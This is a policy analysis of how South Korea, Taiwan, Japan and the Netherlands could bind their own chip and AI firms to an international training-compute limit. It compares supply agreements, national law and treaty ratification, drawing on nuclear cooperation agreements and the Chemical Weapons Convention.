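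A count of finished chips is probably not a core technology. But an inspector verifying the count would also see the fab's layout, its machines and the order of the production steps. A dispute in 2018 suggests how broadly the Korean government may interpret the law. Former Samsung workers who had fallen ill wanted reports on chemical exposure in the company's chip plants. An expert committee of the trade ministry found that the reports contained national core technology, partly because they revealed details of the production process, and Samsung was able to withhold parts of them. A Korean company could make a stronger version of the same argument against a foreign inspector.

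#### Taiwan's trade secrets

Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime to disclose another party's trade secret without permission. If the secret is meant for use abroad, the penalty is one to ten years in prison. TSMC may reveal its own yields, but it also holds its customers' chip designs and order volumes. It would need each customer's consent, or a law requiring the report, to report how many processors it makes for that customer.

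Taiwan's National Security Act sets harsher penalties for the most sensitive technologies. Amendments in 2022 set prison terms of 5 to 12 years for illegally obtaining or disclosing secrets about "national core key technologies" for a foreign country's benefit. The government's first list, in December 2023, had 22 such technologies, including processes for making chips at 14 nanometers and below. TSMC uses such processes to make all of its current AI processors.

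In August 2025 prosecutors used the law in a case involving a company from a friendly country. They charged three former TSMC engineers, one of whom had gone to work for Japan's Tokyo Electron, over secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometer process. An employee who secretly gave production data to American or international inspectors could face similar charges. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared rely partly on protecting whistleblowers. In Taiwan, local law would have to provide that protection, because a promise from the US government would not stop a Taiwanese prosecutor.

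The South Korean and Taiwanese governments could remove these obstacles by approving particular disclosures or by passing an exception for inspectors. American law can attach more serious consequences to refusing, but it cannot grant that permission.

### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can run such a system in private industry. It entered into force in 1997 and has 193 member states, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out its inspections. The treaty requires members to pass the laws needed to apply it to their companies.

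Many chemicals that could go into weapons also have ordinary uses. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year must declare this to its own government, which passes the declaration to the OPCW. International inspectors may visit plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year. The thresholds are lower for more dangerous chemicals with fewer commercial uses, and higher for common organic chemicals. The AI proposals similarly put heavier duties on larger clusters and training runs.

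About 4,900 industrial sites worldwide are open to inspection. In 2019 the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections, or about one for every 20 sites. Most sites get 120 hours' notice, and the visit lasts no more than 24 hours. The inspectors compare the plant and its records with the declaration and look for signs of undeclared chemicals. Companies can protect some secrets through "managed access", such as covering sensitive equipment or removing papers unrelated to the inspection.

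The MIRI draft borrows the idea of challenge inspections from the Convention, but it would be far more intrusive in most respects:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks | Occasional visits, usually of up to 24 hours | Continuous monitoring of declared data centers |
| Deadline for access to a suspected site | 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country | 24 hours after the Executive Council orders the inspection |
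| Who can stop a challenge inspection | Three quarters of the Executive Council | Any member of the Executive Council, at first the United States or China |

Occasional visits can work for a chemical plant because its tanks and pipes are hard to move and often hold traces of what the plant has made. But a truck could carry away several hundred H100s in a night, and a finished training run leaves no residue in the building. A register with unannounced yearly visits might be enough to confirm that declared chips had not disappeared, but it would not be enough to enforce a training limit, since a large cluster can pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a day or two.

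The Convention's record is also weaker on suspected cheating than on routine declarations. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, partly because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing. Members have also limited inspectors' powers in their own laws. A 1998 US law, for example, lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If South Korea copied that provision for AI, it could keep inspectors out of the data centers that other countries most wanted to see.

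Taiwan is not a member of the Convention, and OPCW inspectors do not visit its chemical plants.

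## How a host government can bind its own firms

A host government can ban a training run on chips that a company bought years ago, fine a data center for hiding chips, and give inspectors the right to enter. The US government has at best a weak legal basis for doing any of this in South Korea or Japan. The host government could commit to these measures in a supply agreement with the United States, write them into its own law, or ratify an AI agreement that contains them.

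| | Supply agreement with Washington | National law | Ratified AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Mainly the goods supplied and what people make with them | Companies on the country's territory, wherever their chips came from | Any activity the text names, anywhere on the territory |
| Who enforces it | The host government; Washington can stop supplies | The host government and its courts | The host government, with foreign inspectors if the text allows them |
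| Who can end it | Either government after notice; the two together can relax it at any time | The host's parliament, or ministers for some rules | The host state, usually after notice |
| Which foreign governments can insist on it | The United States | None | All the other parties |

### A supply agreement with Washington

The United States has long used supply agreements to influence what other countries do with nuclear technology. Under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, it generally cannot export reactors or reactor fuel to a country without an agreement between the two governments about their use. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists nine conditions that the agreement must normally meet, including that the buyer get US approval before enriching or reprocessing the material.

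Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. Both are used in nuclear power, but they can also produce material for bombs.

#### How the consent rights work

The U.S. and Japanese governments' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America* and Japan, signed in 1987, attaches the consent rights to particular goods:

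1. Before a shipment, the supplying government notifies the other in writing. The receiving government must confirm in writing that it will hold the goods subject to the agreement.
2. The goods remain subject to the agreement while they are in the country. So does any plutonium that someone produces with them.
3. Japan may reprocess used fuel only "if the parties agree". It may enrich the uranium to just under 20 percent uranium-235 without asking, but needs US agreement to go further.
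4. If Japan breaks these terms, the United States can demand the goods back, but must pay their fair market value.

The rights also cover some material that never came from the United States. A Japanese utility that burns French-enriched uranium in an American-supplied reactor needs US consent to reprocess the used fuel. All US agreements of this kind restrict foreign material used in American-supplied facilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015).

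Washington needed Japan's agreement because US law could only stop the export of nuclear fuel. Once the fuel was in Japan, a Japanese reprocessing plant had no duty to obey an American official until Japan's promise created one. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Japan's parliament approved the agreement in May 1988.

Since July 2018, either government has been able to end the agreement on six months' notice, according to The Japan Times (2018). But the consent rights over goods already delivered would continue. BIS has no comparable rights over an AI chip that a Korean company bought without a license.

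#### Stricter terms for South Korea

South Korea's 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States gives it less freedom. According to the text quoted by HeraldK, South Korea may enrich American-supplied uranium only to less than 20 percent, and only if the two governments "agree in writing" after talks in a joint commission. The commission met in 2016, 2017 and 2018 and then stopped meeting regularly (Orta 2026, *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era*). A ten-year joint study of reprocessing ended without a clear answer.

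Many South Koreans resent these terms, especially because Japan received 30 years of advance consent to reprocess in 1988. Shim (2025), in *Toward a Mutually Complementary Revision of the ROK-US Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, calls the need for case-by-case consent a restriction on South Korea's sovereign rights. South Korea accepted such terms partly because it depended on American technology. When President Park Chung-hee explored building nuclear weapons in the 1970s, Washington used the prospect of continued cooperation to bring the country back to peaceful uses of nuclear technology. South Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975.

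#### What domestic technology escapes

The 2015 agreement restricts what South Korea does with American materials and technology. It does not prohibit the country from developing enrichment or reprocessing, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025) points out. A Korean plant that used Korean centrifuges to enrich uranium with no American connection would not need US consent under the agreement.

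South Korea would still face other obstacles. In a 1992 declaration with North Korea, it promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants, although the North has long ignored its own promise. Some other uranium suppliers, such as Australia and Canada, attach their own conditions. Used fuel is harder to free from American control than fresh uranium, because several South Korean reactors came from American suppliers.

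#### Could an AI chip agreement copy this?

An AI chip agreement could copy much of the nuclear model. Korea might promise that nobody would use an American-supplied chip in a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP unless both governments agreed. BIS would not have to argue that training was a new end use, because the promise would cover the run itself. The two governments could also keep the promise in force after the agreement ended.

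Chips already in Korea would be a problem. The 1987 agreement with Japan covered older nuclear material only if an earlier agreement already did. No such agreement exists for AI chips, so Korea would have to volunteer to include the chips its companies already own. Washington would have to offer something in return, most likely better access to new chips.

The agreement would also have to define a supplied chip by its American design, or by whether US export law covers it. The definition of a supplied item used in nuclear agreements covers goods moving between the two countries, directly or through a third, but an Nvidia processor can go from a Taiwanese factory to a Korean data center without entering the United States.

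Suppose a Korean company trained a model on 9,000 Nvidia chips and 1,000 Korean ones. The agreement could treat the whole training run as covered, as the nuclear agreements cover foreign uranium in an American reactor. But if the company used only chips that Rebellions designed and Samsung made, a promise about American-supplied chips would not apply. US export law covers those chips too, but Korea might refuse to accept that claim in an agreement.

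A supply agreement can close this gap if the buyer promises not to carry out an activity at all. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel anywhere on its territory, even with its own technology. Few other countries have wanted to make the same promise. The Obama administration decided in 2013 not to require it from every partner, and the 2014 agreement with Vietnam contains only a political statement that Vietnam intends to buy its fuel abroad. A similar promise about AI would probably be harder for South Korea, which already trains large models and has its own chip designers, than the nuclear promise was for the Emirates, which had no nuclear industry to give up.

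The Commerce Department's draft of early 2026, since withdrawn, took a step toward such agreements by seeking security assurances from governments hosting the largest data centers. But a government that gave assurances about one data center could still allow unlimited training in another.

#### Washington can relax its own terms

Consent rights work only as long as the US government wants to use them. Before 1988, Japan needed US permission to operate a reprocessing plant, as the Associated Press' *U.S. and Japan Reach Agreement to Update Nuclear Reprocessing Pact* (1987) reported. A new agreement replaced this requirement with "blanket consent". GAO, Congress's audit office, objected that the agreement would leave the United States with "no effective control" over reprocessing in Japan, but Congress let it take effect.

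Washington is now softening its position on Korea too. In November 2025 it announced support for a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing there. Connery (2026), in *Operationalizing U.S.–ROK Nuclear Cooperation*, reports that the two governments held working-group talks in June 2026. Connery expects Seoul to point to a new US agreement with Saudi Arabia that reportedly does not ban enrichment.

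The Saudi agreement also shows how other interests can enter a supply deal. The two governments signed it on July 22, 2026. The next day President Trump added a final condition, that Saudi Arabia normalize relations with Israel, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*. A government that wanted AI chips could face similar demands, and Washington could excuse it from a training limit in exchange for something unrelated to AI. China would have no right to object, because it would not be a party to the deal.

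### The host state's own law

The EU's AI Act applies in the Netherlands, and South Korea, Japan and Taiwan have their own AI laws. None of these laws caps computing power or bans training runs above a certain size.

| Law | Training threshold in FLOP | Duties for a company that trains a model above it | Maximum fine for breaking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
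| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, plus two other tests | Manage risks, submit the results to the science minister, report safety incidents | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | None | None tied to the size of a run | None |
| Taiwan's AI Basic Act | None | None | None |

#### The EU's presumption

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can try to show that the model nonetheless poses no systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice may be due before training ends.

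The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and, if necessary, order them to restrict or withdraw a model. These duties apply to models that companies put on the EU market, so a Dutch company that trained a model purely for research and never released it would generally be outside the Act, however large the training run.

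The company in the earlier example, which ran 10,000 H100s for 90 days, would reach nearly eight times the EU threshold. If it planned to release the model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission but could finish the run.

#### South Korea's higher threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the act made South Korea the first country to formally set safety requirements for the most powerful AI. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the requirements apply only to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP in total, use cutting-edge technology, and are likely to have a widespread and significant effect on fundamental rights.

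Eichen explains that developers of such models must update their list of risks every quarter and report a safety incident within 24 hours. They have three months to submit documents after deciding that a model meets the tests. The law therefore mainly requires developers to report what they are doing about a model's risks, and they do not need permission to train it. LG's EXAONE 4.0 used less than 3 percent of the threshold.

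The fine is also tiny compared with the cost of training. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at half the chips' top speed costs about $56 million. A fine of $20,000 would add less than 0.04 percent to that. The science ministry has promised what the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* calls a "minimum regulation" approach. It will generally delay fines for at least a year.

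Even so, the law would be a useful starting point for stricter rules. The ministry can already demand data, inspect companies and order them to correct violations. A presidential decree sets the 10²⁶ figure, so the government could lower it without a vote in the National Assembly. But the government would probably need a new act to ban large training runs, because the Korean constitution allows restrictions on people's rights only by an act of the Assembly.

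#### Principles in Japan and Taiwan

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The law set up an AI headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national AI plan. It directs businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies. The law contains no penalties, so the government relies on companies' wish to stay on good terms with officials.

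Taiwan's AI Basic Act took effect on January 14, 2026. It sets out seven principles, including safety and accountability (Tseng and Cheng, *The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is promulgated and enters into force*), but imposes no duties on private companies (Li and Hsiung, *AI Watch*). The government has until January 2028 to bring other laws into line with the act (Tseng, *AI Basic Act*). In May 2026 it set up a committee to oversee this work (Taipei Times, 2026).

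The *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs calls for an AI risk classification system and rules based on it. Those rules could in principle cover training, but the law's supporters have mostly presented it as a way to promote AI. An early draft exempted research from its liability rules until someone put the AI to use, according to Mondaq.

#### The Nexperia order

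Governments can also act against a single company without a new law. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 for the first time. He feared that Nexperia's management was moving technology and production capacity out of Europe.

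The order barred Nexperia for a year from moving its assets, technology or operations without permission, but let it keep making chips. In a separate case, a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in the company under a temporary manager's control.

According to court documents, US officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to avoid US restrictions on Wingtech's subsidiaries. The United States could threaten to cut off Nexperia's American supplies, but only Dutch authorities could take control of the company's decisions.

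China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged most of the company's chips. Carmakers began to run short of them, and Karremans suspended the order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it, but the court's measures remained in place.

The Dutch government could move just as fast against a company about to start a dangerous training run, but it might need a different law. Parliament wrote the 1952 act to keep essential goods available in an emergency, so a court might not accept it as grounds for switching off a data center. The order also applied to only one company, so it would be a poor model for a register or a limit that thousands of chip owners must follow.

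#### A law without a treaty

National law can cover everything that a US supply agreement would probably miss, including old chips and Korean designs. The host government can also collect electricity records, license data centers and send police to a site that refuses entry. It can do this without ratification, as the Dutch and Japanese governments did when they tightened their export controls in 2023.

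But a parliament can repeal its own laws. If Korea banned large training runs in 2027 and lifted the ban in 2029, China could complain, but Korea would not have broken a promise to it.

A government could make its law more dependable by publicly promising other countries to keep it in force. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its ministers' public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The court looked for a clear intention to be bound, so a vague speech about responsible AI would not be enough. Even a binding promise would lack the inspections and procedures for settling disputes that a treaty can provide.

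### Ratification

A state that ratifies a treaty makes a promise to the other parties, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars it from using its own law as an excuse for breaking that promise. If Korea ratified a training limit and its National Assembly then repealed the law enforcing it, Korean law might allow Korean companies to exceed the limit, but Korea would be violating the treaty.

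The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) nuclear safeguards, which consist of inspections and accounting rules, work in this way alongside the US supply agreements. South Korea accepted them directly in *The Text of the Agreement of 31 October 1975* (IAEA, 1976). Kerr and Nikitin explain that such agreements cover nuclear material in "all peaceful nuclear activities within the territory of the State", whoever supplied the technology.

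In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium without telling the IAEA. The amount was far too small for a weapon, but South Korea had to explain itself to the IAEA's board, on which China has a seat. A promise that covered only American-supplied goods would not have given China this chance to question South Korea.

#### From the treaty to the company

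Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to forbid people and companies "anywhere on its territory" to do what the treaty forbids states to do, and to make violations a crime. Each member must also extend those criminal laws to its citizens abroad, name a national authority to deal with the inspectors and other members, and tell the inspecting organization what laws it has passed.

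An AI agreement with a similar article would require Korea to stop a banned training run by any company on its territory, whether the chips came from Nvidia, Samsung or a scrap dealer. Korea would also have to prosecute a Korean citizen who carried out the run in Malaysia.

Ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention does not guarantee that a country will pass the laws needed to carry it out, or that those laws will work. By October 2003, more than six years after the Convention took effect, only about a third of its members had laws covering all the main requirements. The United States ratified it in 1997 and passed its main implementing law in 1998, but did not open its chemical industry to inspections until 2000.

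A gap between ratifying an AI agreement and passing the laws to enforce it would undermine the agreement, since a large cluster can exceed a training limit within days. The drafters could require each state to pass its laws before ratifying, as Japan did with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995.

#### Approval in the Netherlands and the EU

The Dutch constitution requires parliament to approve most treaties before the Netherlands can be bound. A treaty counts as approved if neither chamber, nor a fifth of the members of either chamber, asks for a vote within 30 days of receiving it. An AI agreement that affected ASML would almost certainly get a vote. A treaty that conflicted with the constitution would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

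The Netherlands might not be able to accept the whole agreement alone. The EU has exclusive power over trade policy, which could include rules on importing and exporting chips. It also has exclusive power over agreements that could affect existing EU rules, and a limit on training general-purpose models could affect the AI Act. But each member state remains responsible for its own national security, so the Dutch government would have a strong claim to decide on inspections of sensitive sites.

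In September 2024 the European Commission signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on behalf of the EU, and the member states did not sign it separately. If negotiators treated a training limit the same way, the EU's governments and the European Parliament would have to approve it, and Dutch ratification would not be enough. The nuclear model is similar, because the US agreement that covers the Netherlands is with Euratom, the European nuclear organization.

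The agreement could also be "mixed", with both the EU and its member states joining. Ratifying a mixed agreement can take a long time. The EU and Canada signed a mixed trade agreement in 2016, and about ten member states had still not ratified it nine years later. But most of it has applied provisionally since 2017, and an AI agreement could also start provisionally if its text and the governments allowed it.

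#### Approval in Japan and South Korea

In Japan, the cabinet concludes treaties, but parliament must approve those that need new laws, cost significant public money or have major political importance. A training limit would need a new law and so would require approval. The lower house prevails if the two houses cannot settle a disagreement or if the upper house fails to act within 30 days. A government with a firm majority in the lower house can therefore usually complete the process within months.

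South Korea's president ratifies treaties, but the National Assembly must consent, by simple majority, to those that restrict sovereignty, impose a heavy financial burden or require legislation. An AI agreement with foreign inspectors and a training limit would probably fall into at least two of these categories. Once in force, a treaty has the same legal force as an ordinary statute, but the Assembly would still have to create penalties for companies.

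Politics can considerably slow a host government's efforts to bind its own firms. South Korea and the United States signed a free trade agreement in June 2007 and then renegotiated parts of it. The National Assembly did not approve it until November 2011, when an opposition member set off tear gas in the chamber.

#### Taiwan's substitute

Taiwan would need a different instrument. Its nuclear agreement with the United States is between the two sides' unofficial representative offices and has had no end date since 2014. The IAEA also applies safeguards in Taiwan, including the more demanding measures in its model Additional Protocol, although Taiwan is not an IAEA member. An equivalent for AI could combine an agreement between these offices, a Taiwanese law, and an arrangement with the inspecting body.

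### Why China would want the allies' own promises

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a US–China treaty does not bind Korea. Even if the United States kept a promise to China to refuse chips to a Korean company that breaks a training limit, the training could still go ahead, because the treaty would not oblige Korea to stop the company.

The nuclear agreements give China another reason to doubt how firmly Washington would use its influence. The US has loosened its consent rights over Japan and Korea, or may soon do so, through bilateral deals that did not include China.

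If Korea itself made the promise, China could ask it for an explanation, use the agreement's dispute procedures and, after a serious violation, suspend some of China's own duties. The United States would gain the same rights against Korea, so it could press Korea without relying on export law. Korea would also gain rights, including the right to complain about a secret Chinese training run, which it would not have if it had only made a supply agreement with Washington or passed its own law.

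The other parties would still depend on Korea to keep its word. A ratified promise gives them a right to complain and perhaps to inspect, but no power to arrest the managers of a Korean data center.

### Should the agreement wait for the allies?

Negotiators could have the agreement take effect only after the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea ratify it. This would assure China that it would not have to limit its own companies while Korean ones trained AI models freely. But each of the three could withhold ratification to demand more chips, security guarantees or an exemption. A slow EU procedure could also delay the agreement for years, even if no one opposed it.

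Some treaties require ratification by states that together account for a set share of an activity. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed at least 11 ratifications from parties that together used two-thirds of those chemicals. This formula would not work well for AI. About 82 percent of AI computing power is in the United States and China, so those two could meet a two-thirds threshold for computing power without any of the host states. A threshold based on chip production would require Taiwan, which cannot ratify.

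The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, suggests a better compromise. By default, it would enter into force only after every state in the region had ratified it and several other conditions were met, but each state could waive those conditions for itself. Eleven had done so by April 1969, which was enough for the treaty to take effect among them. Brazil ratified in 1968 without a waiver and was not bound until 1994.

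An AI agreement could name the three allies as necessary parties but let the United States and China start without one of them if both agreed. Each of the two could then judge whether the missing ally mattered. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, China would have good reason to wait for South Korea, where LG, SK Telecom and Upstage have all exceeded that amount. If it were 10²⁶, China might accept South Korea joining a year or two late, as long as inspectors or published records could show that no Korean company was close to the limit.

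Since the agreement could not list Taiwan among the states that must ratify, it could make the limits on China and the United States depend on the inspecting body finding that monitoring had begun in Taiwan's fabs. Beijing could agree to that without recognizing Taiwan as a state, but Taiwan's government would still have to let the inspectors in.
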